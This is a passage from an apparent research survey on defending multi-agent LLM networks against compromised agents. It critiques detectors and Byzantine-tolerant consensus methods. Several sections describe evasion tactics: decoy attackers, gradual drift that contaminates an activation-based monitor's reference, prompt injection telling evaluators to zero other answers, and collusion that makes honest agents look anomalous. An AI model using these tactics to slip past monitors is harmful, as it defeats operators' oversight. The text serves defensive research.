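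| Layout | AUC: ordinary | AUC: imitation | ASR: ordinary | ASR: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.0% | 76.9% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| Tree | 74.7% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 85.8% | 83.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 75.1% | 77.8% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

BlindGuard's average AUC fell only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.6%. Either BlindGuard detects imitators well, or the new instructions barely changed what the attackers wrote. Miao and colleagues don't report how similar the messages became, or how much harm the imitators did without a defence. An attacker that reproduces sound reasoning may persuade fewer agents.

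Miao and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of their own system, BlindGuard, and explain that it can miss attackers whose replies stay too close to the rest of the discussion. On the question about a pupil's homework, for example, some attackers stayed on the subject and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway.

In the second test, one compromised agent acted as a decoy, writing something irrelevant to attract the detector's attention while its partners argued more subtly. In the chain, star and random layouts, the ASR after three rounds was 17.3% to 19.3% with BlindGuard and 19.7% to 20.0% with G-Safeguard, compared with 30.8% to 35.7% without a defence. BlindGuard's ASR was 0.7 to 2.7 points lower than G-Safeguard's. Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard also had the higher AUC, but they give no AUC figures for this test.

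The decoy had little chance of working if BlindGuard kept its usual three flags for three attackers. The decoy is itself an attacker, so flagging it still leaves one flag for each of its two partners. A decoy is more useful when there are more attackers than flags, or against a detector such as GUARDIAN, which removes one agent per round and would remove the decoy first.

In both tests, the attackers followed instructions that Miao and colleagues had fixed in advance. The attackers never saw a suspicion score and could not revise a message that BlindGuard had flagged.

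### Agents that act at irregular times

Graph detectors such as G-Safeguard process a conversation round by round, but many agent networks have no rounds. Each agent starts work when a task reaches it, so one agent may write ten messages while another writes none. If the detector takes the latest message from each agent, it compares new answers with old ones, and an old answer may look abnormal only because the discussion has moved on. INFA-Guard (Zhou et al.) depends on rounds even more, because it has separate network layers for early and late rounds.

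Xu and colleagues go further and write that graph neural networks fundamentally fail in such settings. They cite Solodova, Richardson and colleagues (2024). *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild* studies a different arrangement, in which each robot or sensor computes its own part of the graph neural network and passes the results to its neighbours, with no central control.

For example, three nodes in a line hold the numbers 1, 0 and 1, and each node updates by adding its neighbours' numbers to its own. If all three update together, the result is 1, 2, 1. If they update one after another from left to right, the last node uses its neighbour's new number and the result is 1, 2, 3. The output then depends on the order of the updates, which was not part of the network's training. Solodova and colleagues found that networks designed to repeat their updates until the numbers stop changing can avoid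 this problem, as long as delays are limited.

A central detector that reads a complete log can run all its updates in the proper order, so it can avoid this failure. It still has to handle old and missing messages, which is a milder problem.

### How AcMAS reads an agent's activations

Xu and colleagues built a detector, AcMAS, that uses neither the graph nor the text. It reads the activations of each agent's own model, one agent at a time, so it needs no rounds. (A-Trust also looks inside a model, but at the attention a separate reader pays to a message.)

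When an agent has written a response, AcMAS takes the list of numbers h in the model's final layer at the last token. This list depends on everything the model has read and written so far. AcMAS compares it with a reference μ, built beforehand from responses known to be sound:

μ = average of h / (length of h) over the sound responses

Dividing by the length means that only the direction of each list counts. The suspicion score is the cosine distance from the reference:

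δ = 1 − cosine similarity of h and μ

AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12 (an angle of about 28°). Lowering the threshold to 0.08 increased the false positive rate to 12%, and raising the threshold to 0.16 made AcMAS miss 15% of compromised agents. The reference normally used 100 sound responses, but about 50 worked nearly as well.

The tests covered prompt injection, tool attacks and memory attacks on five sets of tasks, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the average F1 and the range of AUC across the five sets.

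| Detector | F1: fixed rounds | F1: irregular | AUC: fixed rounds | AUC: irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 98.7–99.5% | 97.6–98.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 90.6–94.3% | 61.4–70.6% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 78.1–82.2% | 50.3–55.2% |

### Whether the comparison is fair

Xu and colleagues summarise these results as 0.94 against 0.72 in fixed rounds and 0.93 against 0.38 at irregular times, but the two comparisons use different baselines. The 0.72 is G-Safeguard's average (0.71 when recalculated from the table of results), while the 0.38 matches the combined average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Against G-Safeguard alone, the gap at irregular times is 0.50 rather than 0.55.

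A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the graph detectors to networks without rounds. They don't specify which messages went into each graph, or whether they retrained G-Safeguard on irregular conversations. Roles may also have affected the results, because a detector that looks for unusual agents could easily flag a specialist, whatever the timing of its messages. Xu and colleagues write that agents in fixed rounds typically share one prompt, while those that communicate at irregular times have prompts for specialised roles. Elsewhere, they write that the roles were identical in both conditions.

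The choice of threshold probably explains part of the gap in fixed rounds. G-Safeguard ranked the agents well there, with an AUC above 90%, so a better threshold might have raised its F1. Xu and colleagues tuned AcMAS's threshold on labelled attacks to get the highest F1, and don't report doing the same for the other methods. That tuning also means AcMAS needs attack examples, even though its reference comes only from sound behaviour.

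It is also unclear whether the activations AcMAS uses reflect corrupted reasoning or only a different kind of prompt. In the published example of a memory attack, the sound agents are told to answer the question, while the compromised agents are given passages and told to convince the others. Giving sound agents the second prompt with true passages would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues report no such test.

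Another of their experiments strengthens the doubt. AcMAS flagged every sound agent on a set of tool tasks when its reference was built from CommonsenseQA. After they added 200 sound responses from the tool tasks to the original 100, it still flagged 16% of sound agents, and 7% after they added 300. The activations evidently depend heavily on the kind of task. This is a problem for networks without rounds, where AcMAS keeps one fixed reference on the assumption that sound reasoning looks much the same across tasks.

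AcMAS needs access to activations, so it works only with models that the operator runs. Each model needs its own reference because the activations of different models aren't comparable. None of the tests mixed models within one network. In the main tests, at most 40% of the agents were compromised, though one additional test went up to 75%. The false positive rate of 4% to 7% applies to every check. At 5% per check, and if the errors are independent, an uncompromised agent that takes 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

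### Updating the reference

In networks with fixed rounds, AcMAS adjusts its reference as the discussion proceeds:

new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × average over the agents not flagged in the last round

This lets the reference follow normal changes in the conversation, but every attacker that AcMAS misses also contributes to the reference. Suppose three of eight agents are compromised and stay just inside the threshold, all 28° from the reference in the same direction. After one update, the reference turns about 3° towards them, so they can move another 3° away from sound behaviour without being flagged. If they continue, the reference settles about 17° from where it began, and the attackers end up 45° from the original reference, far beyond the original threshold. Three updates turn the reference by only about 8°, so the danger is greatest if the operator carries the reference over from one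 task to the next.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gradual shifts are an open problem, but argue that an attacker would struggle to sustain such an attack for long while passing every check. They suggest updating the reference only with responses that AcMAS classifies as sound, but the formula already does that.

Keeping the reference fixed would prevent the contamination. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, doing so lowered the F1 from 0.95 to 0.87 in the setting with fixed rounds. But AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same questions in the setting with irregular timing, where the reference is always fixed. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is hard to tell how much an operator would lose by not updating the reference.

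### Repair in place of removal

Removing a compromised agent works badly in a team of specialists. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, three agents have to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first identifies J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, and the third names the country. A false memory makes the second agent report England instead of Bloemfontein. If a detector removes that agent, the third doesn't get the birthplace it needs to name the country.

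AcMAS instead changes the flagged agent's activation and has the model write its response again:

new h = h + λ × (μ − h)
λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1

When δ is 0.235, λ is 0.5, so the activation moves halfway to the reference. The extra pass adds about 12% to the model's running time, but only for flagged agents.

The formula must be incomplete, because the reference has a length of at most 1, while a model's activations are usually much longer. If h has a length of 100 and λ is 0.5, the result contains 50 units of the old direction and at most half a unit of the new one, so the direction hardly changes. Xu and colleagues presumably rescale either the reference or the activation. When δ is 0.35 or more, the formula replaces the activation entirely with the reference, which is an average over many other questions. That average seems unlikely to help the agent recall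 where Tolkien was born.

The reported results are nevertheless very good. With AcMAS, networks completed about 97% of tasks under attack, compared with 83% with G-Safeguard, which isolates the agents it flags. "Completed" means only that the network produced a final answer, right or wrong. The share of correct answers is more informative:

| Questions | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | AcMAS |
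|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 81.3% |
| HotPotQA | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |

Most of AcMAS's benefit seems to come from repairing the flagged agents. When Xu and colleagues kept its detector but isolated those agents instead of repairing them, the HotPotQA network completed 68% of tasks and 15% of attacks succeeded. G-Safeguard had the same figures, which is odd because AcMAS's detector had a much higher F1.

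INFA-Guard rewrites infected agents' replies, and PropGuard corrects an attack at its source. To find that source, PropGuard records the conversation's replies, which take little compute to scan for signs of risk, and each agent's full state, which it uses for tracing. AcMAS leaves false memories in place, so it has to catch and correct an agent every time the agent reads one.

Repair suits an agent that its operator still controls. If the agent belongs to the attacker, nobody else can steer its activations or clean its memory, so isolation may be the only option.

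### Tests against an attacker who knows the detector

Defences that seem strong often fail when someone deliberately attacks them. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system that sets traps for hijacked agents, cites tests of 12 earlier defences by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who knew which defence they faced could bypass all 12.

A convincing test of a detector would therefore meet these conditions:

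- The attacker has a copy of the detector and can revise its messages after seeing their scores.
- The attacker keeps trying until further attempts stop helping.
- The operator fixes the threshold in advance and measures false alarms when there is no attack.
- The results include the harm that the same attack does without a detector.

AcMAS has not had such a test, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work. Because the models are open, an attacker could build a similar reference from ordinary tasks and try out its prompts in private.

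Zhang, Zheng and Chen came closer to normal-looking messages in 2026 with three attacks designed to defeat text embeddings. In the first, the attacker shifts its position gradually. In the second, it hides a short harmful part in otherwise harmless text. In the third, it encourages disagreement so that the uncompromised agents no longer resemble one another. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote on MMLU questions with Llama 3.1-8B.

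| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Blatant | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual shift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Hidden in sound text | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

GUARDIAN did worse than no defence against all three subtle attacks, and G-Safeguard did worse against one. But an informed attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the defence in place. By that worst-case measure, both detectors still helped, because they forced the attacker to give up its most damaging method. The lowest accuracy under attack was 21.4% without a defence and 30.2% with either detector.

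The pattern varied with the model and the questions. In seven of nine combinations of the two, average accuracy under the subtle attacks was lower with GUARDIAN than with no defence. With G-Safeguard, it was lower than with no defence in three of the nine.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen's confidence filter blocks messages containing words that the model generated with very low confidence. It gave the highest accuracy under attack in all nine combinations. However, they designed the attacks to evade detection based on embeddings, so the filter has not been tested against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. The confidence signal also weakens as sound agents repeat what the attackers wrote. When no messages were filtered, its ability to separate subtle attackers from sound agents, apparently measured as AUC, fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third.

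The attackers in these tests seem to have followed specially written prompts, without seeing a detector's scores. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that uses feedback. One language model drafts false answers, a copy of the target system processes them, and a second model assesses the outcome and suggests improvements. This repeats for 15 rounds. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the system's rule and every uncompromised agent's answer.

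They tested the attack on rules for combining the answers of ten agents, two of them compromised. It succeeded on up to 100% of tasks against existing rules, but on almost no tasks against their own rule, SecMAS. An attacker who didn't know the rule, the model that combined the answers, or the uncompromised agents' answers could still make a system that summarises the answers go wrong on 61% of news tasks.

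SecMAS scores each answer by adding up its similarity to the six most similar of the other nine, and picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose sound answers have a similarity of 0.9 with one another, and the two false answers are identical but have a similarity of 0.6 with the sound ones:

sound answer: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4
false answer: 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0

To be chosen, the false answers would need a similarity above 0.88 with the sound ones. That is hard when a false answer has to differ greatly in meaning from the right one, but may be easy when the two differ by a single digit. The proof behind SecMAS also guarantees less than the test results show. If every sound answer has a similarity above 0.95 with the correct one, the proof guarantees only that the chosen answer has a similarity above 0.49 with it.

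The feedback may have been less useful to the attackers than it could have been. The second model judged the system's final choice, so an attacker whose answer lost narrowly learned little about how close it had come. Wang, Chen and Gong also set the rule to expect two attackers, the true number. SecMAS chooses an answer without identifying which agents sent the false ones, so the compromised agents stay in the network and can try again on the next task.

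## When the attacker controls many or most of the agents

Many detectors compare each agent with the others, so they work only while enough of the others are uncompromised. Published tests rarely raise the number of attackers very far. Shi and colleagues put three attackers among eight agents because earlier papers had done so. With more attackers, or attackers that behave more alike, such a detector may miss them and flag the uncompromised agents instead.

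### When a similarity score turns against sound agents

BlindGuard, the detector by Miao and colleagues, flags the agents with the lowest average similarity to the rest. Suppose m of n agents are compromised. Let h be the average similarity between two sound agents, a the average between two compromised agents, and c the average between a sound agent and a compromised one. A compromised agent has m − 1 partners and faces n − m sound agents, so its similarities to the others add up to:

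(m − 1)a + (n − m)c

For a sound agent, the total is:

(n − m − 1)h + mc

The detector flags the compromised agents first only if their total is lower:

(m − 1)a + (n − m)c < (n − m − 1)h + mc

(Each agent's similarity to itself would add 1 to every total and leave the ranking unchanged.)

The table applies the formula to eight agents with c = 0.3, using similarities invented for illustration.

| Compromised agents | a | h | Total, compromised | Total, sound | Flagged first |
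|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | compromised |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 | sound |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | compromised |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | sound |

If attackers and sound agents are equally uniform, the detector flags agents in the smaller group. With five uniform attackers, three sound agents and a detection budget of three, it flags all three sound agents, and edge pruning then blocks their messages.

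The outcome also depends on how similar the agents in each group are to one another. Five attackers who write in different ways are still caught, and would escape only if their similarity to one another rose above 0.6. In the last row, three uniform attackers escape because the sound agents disagree among themselves. At these values of a and c, three such attackers escape whenever h is below 0.6. Attackers can make themselves uniform by sending nearly the same text, but sound agents can't simply decide to agree on a hard question.

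BlindGuard's training should raise h and make the last case less likely, but its main tests always use three attackers, so they don't show at what point the ranking would reverse.

An attacker can also start with a minority of the agents and turn it into a majority. In an example from Yan and colleagues, eight agents, three of them with poisoned memories, discuss whether light fixtures are fixed assets. The first vote is five to three for yes, the right answer, but after one exchange it is five to three for no. A similarity score calculated at that point could make the three agents that kept the right answer look abnormal, because the other five now argue against them. Running the detector before the first exchange avoids this.

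### The classical limit on Byzantine agents

Computer scientists worked out how many unreliable participants a group can tolerate long before language models. The name "Byzantine" comes from a story about generals around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that n participants can reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if:

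n ≥ 3f + 1

Two faults therefore require seven agents and three faults require ten, so a network of eight tolerates two faults and not three.

The proof starts with three generals, one of them a traitor. The commander orders general B to attack and general C to retreat. When B and C compare their orders, no procedure lets B tell whether the commander sent two different orders or C is lying about the one it received.

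No procedure can let eight agents tolerate three faults, because three generals could use it to overcome one traitor, which is impossible. The generals would simulate the eight agents in groups of three, three and two. A single traitor would then control at most three agents, so the procedure would still succeed. The argument doesn't rule out tolerating two faults, because each general could then simulate at most two agents, which covers only six of the eight.

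The limit rests on the assumptions that the participants are fixed and known, that messages arrive within a known time, and that nobody can prove to a third party what someone else told them. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, B can show C the signed order and expose the commander. Agreement is then possible with far more traitors.

Networks of language-model agents often break these assumptions. An attacker with false identities can inflate both n and f. The number of faults can also grow while the agents are working. Chu describes how one compromised sub-agent can pass malicious intent to the peers that trust it, until the whole network is compromised.

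Even within the limit, agreement doesn't guarantee that the agreed value is true. A classical protocol guarantees only that all sound participants settle on the same value, and that they keep their value if they all started with the same one. Suppose that in the eight-agent example only agents 7 and 8 are compromised and push C, while agent 5 mistakenly answers D and the others answer B. Because the sound agents start with different answers, a protocol that works perfectly may still settle on C. If all the sound agents had made the same mistake, the protocol would have preserved it. Signatures don't help, because they only show who wrote an answer.

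### How one Byzantine agent affects agreement

The classical guarantees apply to programs that follow a procedure exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could agree just by talking. Each sound agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents proposed a number, gave a reason, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of them voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. A result counted as valid if all sound agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

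The agents often failed to reach valid agreement even without an attacker. They succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs, with rates of 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning that Byzantine agents might be present, when none were, reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight sound ones, with 25 runs for each number. The success rate collapsed with just one Byzantine agent. The sound agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most failed runs ran out of time. One, two or three Byzantine agents are within the classical limit for networks of nine, ten and eleven, so a proper consensus protocol would still have reached agreement. These attackers were also weaker than classical ones because they had to send everyone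 the same message.

The prompt may have made the collapse worse. The version that warned of Byzantine agents told honest agents that all agents had to propose the same value to win, which a single attacker can prevent indefinitely. Other lines in that prompt required agreement only among the honest agents. The experiment also used only two small models from one family and one attack strategy, so stronger models might do better.

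An operator who needs agents to agree on a number can collect their proposals and have an ordinary program run a classical protocol on them. For longer answers, the program would first need a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Stalling is also hard to catch with detectors that look for false or unusual messages, because an agent that keeps asking for one more round may only seem cautious.

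### Votes weighted by reputation

One way to limit compromised agents is to give them smaller votes. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network*, do this in a system called Trusted MultiLLMN. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless its own is better. The leader's answer passes if its supporters hold more than two-thirds of the total weight, and a second vote confirms it. The weight of model j is:

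weight_j = α × (share of quality)_j + β × (share of trust)_j, with α + β = 1

For the first round, 15 volunteers scored ten models, which gave Qwen 2.5 a quality share of 20.6%, GPT-4o 17.5% and SparkDesk 2.7%. Unequal weights change how many faults the system can tolerate. With ten equal votes, an attacker needs four models to block every decision. If only these quality shares counted, an attacker could block every decision with just Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, which together hold 38%, but not with the five lowest-scoring models, which together hold 26%.

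The proofs in the paper don't allow for an attacker who takes over the model with the most weight. They assume that n = 3f + 1 and that the f Byzantine models hold at most f/n of the weight, which is true only if those models have no more than average weight. That is a fair assumption if the attacker's models have bad records.

Luo and colleagues did not measure a fault rate. They ran no attacking models and drew the trust values from an assumed bell curve. They measured security by how often the leader's answer got enough votes, so a false answer that convinced every model would count as a success. The leader's answer got enough votes more often when trust was more unequal, because a few models then held most of the votes. That concentration also makes those models more valuable to an attacker.

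The leader can also reset the other models' weights at the start of each round, so a compromised leader could give most of the weight to its accomplices. The followers check a signature on the result, but the signature shows only that the votes are genuine, not that the weights are fair.

### Confidence probes and six faults in seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their method, CP-WBFT, works when six of seven agents are Byzantine. The classical limit for seven agents is two.

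CP-WBFT gives more weight to confident answers. In one version, each agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the other, a probe estimates confidence from the model's activations. The probe averages one layer's activations over all the tokens of the answer, compresses the result (typically 4,096 numbers) to 256 numbers, and passes these to a logistic regression trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

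An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the network picks the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties, so it can choose one confident agent's answer over an answer shared by six hesitant ones.

The table gives the results for a complete layout with one strong agent and six "Byzantine" ones. XSTest checks whether models can tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

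| Version | Questions | Agents right before | Agents right after | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | GSM8K | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Probe | GSM8K | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Stated confidence | XSTest | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Probe | XSTest | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

With the probe, the network's answer was right in every layout, but when a "Byzantine" agent sat at the centre of a star, only 28.6% of the individual agents ended up with the right answer.

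The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models rather than attackers, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, and they tried to answer correctly but sometimes failed. Each set had ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In the GSM8K test that used stated confidence, 70% of all agents were right before they communicated. Even if the strong agent never made a mistake, the six weaker agents must have been right about 65% of the time, so they were not a hostile majority.

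A real attacker would also claim a confidence of 1, whatever its answer. The probe is harder to fool this way because it doesn't rely on the agent's stated confidence. But it learned to separate right answers from honest mistakes, and a model instructed to lie may produce quite different activations.

### Ranking by separate evaluators

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, criticise systems with a leader, such as Trusted MultiLLMN, because a compromised leader can waste a round and a mediocre answer can pass when enough voters have nothing better. In their system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer without talking to one another. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and the answer with the best combined score wins.

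To combine the evaluators' lists of scores A_1, A_2 and so on, DecentLLMs uses the geometric median. This is the point z that minimises the total distance to all of them:

|z − A_1| + |z − A_2| + … + |z − A_N|

With only one criterion, it would be the ordinary median, which a few extreme scores move much less than they move an average.

In the published DecentLLMs example, eight uncompromised evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of ten workers, one of them compromised. Jo and Park then added compromised evaluators, which gave the compromised worker 100 points and every other worker zero. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer when six of 14 evaluators were compromised. When seven of 15 were compromised, it chose the compromised worker's answer, although uncompromised evaluators were still the majority.

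Two simpler rules would have done better on the same published totals. A plain average would have chosen a right answer with up to five compromised evaluators, and an ordinary median with up to seven. The geometric median probably did worse than the ordinary median because the compromised evaluators all submitted the same list, while the sound evaluators' lists pointed in slightly different directions and partly cancelled out. Attackers that all behave alike have a similar advantage against BlindGuard's similarity score.

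The test was also easier because the compromised worker inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, so no sound evaluator gave its answer more than 39 points. Worker 8, which was sound but wrong, got between 49 and 100. If the compromised worker had written an answer as convincing as Worker 8's, one colluding evaluator out of nine would have put it first under an ordinary median, by 85 points to 84.

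Jo and Park assume that most workers and most evaluators in DecentLLMs are sound. In principle, the system could survive a hostile majority of workers, because one right answer is enough if the evaluators recognise it, but Jo and Park don't claim this.

### Confidence computed by the receiver

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each agent judge the answers it receives, so that a sender can't vouch for itself. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), starts with every agent answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. Each round then has four steps:

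- Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
- Each agent scores the answers it receives, using its own model.
- It discards up to F answers, taking the lowest scores first and only those below its own score.
- It revises its answer with the help of the remaining ones.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and the other agents' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it discards the three lowest. The classical methods behind SAC work with numbers and discard both the highest and lowest values, but SAC discards only the lowest scores, so it keeps a false answer persuasive enough to score 0.95.

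The communication graph also needs enough links. Lee and colleagues call a graph r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. SAC requires r to be at least F + 1, so that discarding F messages can't split the network into isolated parts. In a complete graph of seven agents, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group, so F can be 3. No graph allows F to reach half the agents, so the guarantee never covers a hostile majority.

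Three faults out of seven is still above the classical limit of two, but SAC guarantees less than a classical protocol. It guarantees that the answers a reliable agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but not that the agents agree or that the answer is true.

The tests compared SAC with the version of CP-WBFT that uses stated confidence. Hostile agents sent answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1. The tests in the first four rows of the table used four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one, while the test in the last row used four strong agents and three hostile ones. All the tests used a complete layout. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

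| Questions | Strong agents right at first | Vote with CP-WBFT | Vote with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT collapsed because an agent that claims full confidence can displace every answer given with less confidence. In a complete layout, every agent reads the lying agent's message and can adopt its answer at once. Lee and colleagues did not test the version with a probe, so these results do not show how it would perform.

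SAC mostly preserved the strong agents' correct first answers. On the HMMT questions, all four strong agents were right from the start, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, but discussion under SAC reduced accuracy to 93%. SAC improved on the strong agents' first answers mainly on MATH-500.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of hostile agents on 30 MATH problems by replacing weak agents with hostile ones. In the complete layout, the majority answer was right 83% of the time with one hostile agent and 93% with three. The difference is only three problems and may be chance, but three hostile agents did no great harm in this test.

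The protection takes a lot of computation. Seven agents and six rounds require 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls to a language model for each question. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

### The trusted reference behind each claim

When most agents are compromised, no method can reliably identify them from the messages alone. Suppose five agents argue for C and three argue for B. The three may be compromised, or the five may be, and they write exactly what sound agents would have written if C were true. The messages are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the messages must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict will be wrong in one of them.

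A method that does better therefore needs a trusted reference, meaning evidence the attacker can't alter. A-Trust learned from labelled examples, and it still flagged most intercepted messages when three of four agents were compromised. Credibility scoring uses an outside reward and was tested with three attackers among five agents. AcMAS compares agents with stored sound responses, though its main tests stopped at 40% of agents compromised. The table shows what each design in this section relies on.

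| Design | Largest "Byzantine" share tested | Who the Byzantine agents were | What the design trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted MultiLLMN | none | no attacking models | the voting weights |
| CP-WBFT, stated confidence | 6 of 7 | weaker models | each agent's word |
| CP-WBFT, probe | 6 of 7 | weaker models | a probe trained on checked answers |
| DecentLLMs | 7 of 15 evaluators (failed) | evaluators giving fixed false scores | the majority of evaluators |
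| SAC | 3 of 7 | agents sending a weaker model's answers | each sound agent's ability to check an answer |

When CP-WBFT uses the confidence that agents state, it has no trusted reference, so a single lying agent could defeat it. The probe provides a trusted reference as long as the operator runs the models. An agent on someone else's computer could send false activations along with its false answer. An attacker who altered the probe's training labels could also make it assign high confidence to errors the attacker chose.

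SAC and DecentLLMs are open to prompt injection for the same reason as the judge in credibility scoring, and neither paper tested this. In SAC, an agent scores all the answers it receives in a single prompt, and the evaluators in DecentLLMs also get all the workers' answers together. One hostile answer could contain an instruction to give every other answer a zero. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt would prevent a hostile answer from directly affecting the others' scores, but would require more model calls.

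The sound agents may also share a weakness. In the SAC tests, all the strong agents in a network ran on the same model. If one of them accepts a false argument, the others can too, and four scores then provide little more evidence than one. Using different models would make this less likely, but models trained on similar text can still share errors.

A reference that doesn't depend on persuasion is safer. A program can run code against a set of tests, check a calculation, or look up a payment in a database that the agents can't edit. With such a check, one sound agent among many attackers is enough to supply the right answer. But if the check can settle every question, the network hardly needs a vote, and the check becomes the attacker's best target. An operator facing a hostile majority has no comparable remedy for questions that nobody can check, such as which of two business plans is better.

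### Whether the attackers acted together

Attackers are more dangerous if they coordinate. Suppose six of seven agents are wrong. If they split evenly among three false options, each option gets two votes, but if they all choose the same one, it gets six. Tests with scattered errors can therefore make a method look much stronger than it would be against collusion.

The six "Byzantine" agents in the CP-WBFT tests did not collude, and each made its own mistakes. In the SAC tests, the hostile agents replayed stored answers and did not react to the discussion. Berdoz and colleagues' attackers could respond to it and kept private notes on their strategy, but the published prompts don't identify the other attackers. Jo and Park's evaluators did collude with the compromised worker, in the simplest way, by giving fixed scores.

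The usual tests with three attackers among eight agents are somewhat closer to collusion, because the attackers often push the same false answer. In the discussion of light fixtures, one message cites the "consensus" among agents that support "no" as a reason to believe them. But the attackers cooperate only by sharing an instruction. They don't plan together, divide up roles, or change tactics after one of them is cut off.

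*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests coordination as a separate condition in a network of six agents. In the "seeded" attack, one compromised agent plants false claims in the first round. In the "coordinated" attack, two compromised agents make matching false claims to create the appearance of agreement. The coordinated attack also has one more attacker, so comparing the two attacks can't show whether any extra harm comes from the coordination or the additional attacker. Comparing two attackers working together with two working separately could isolate the effect of coordination.
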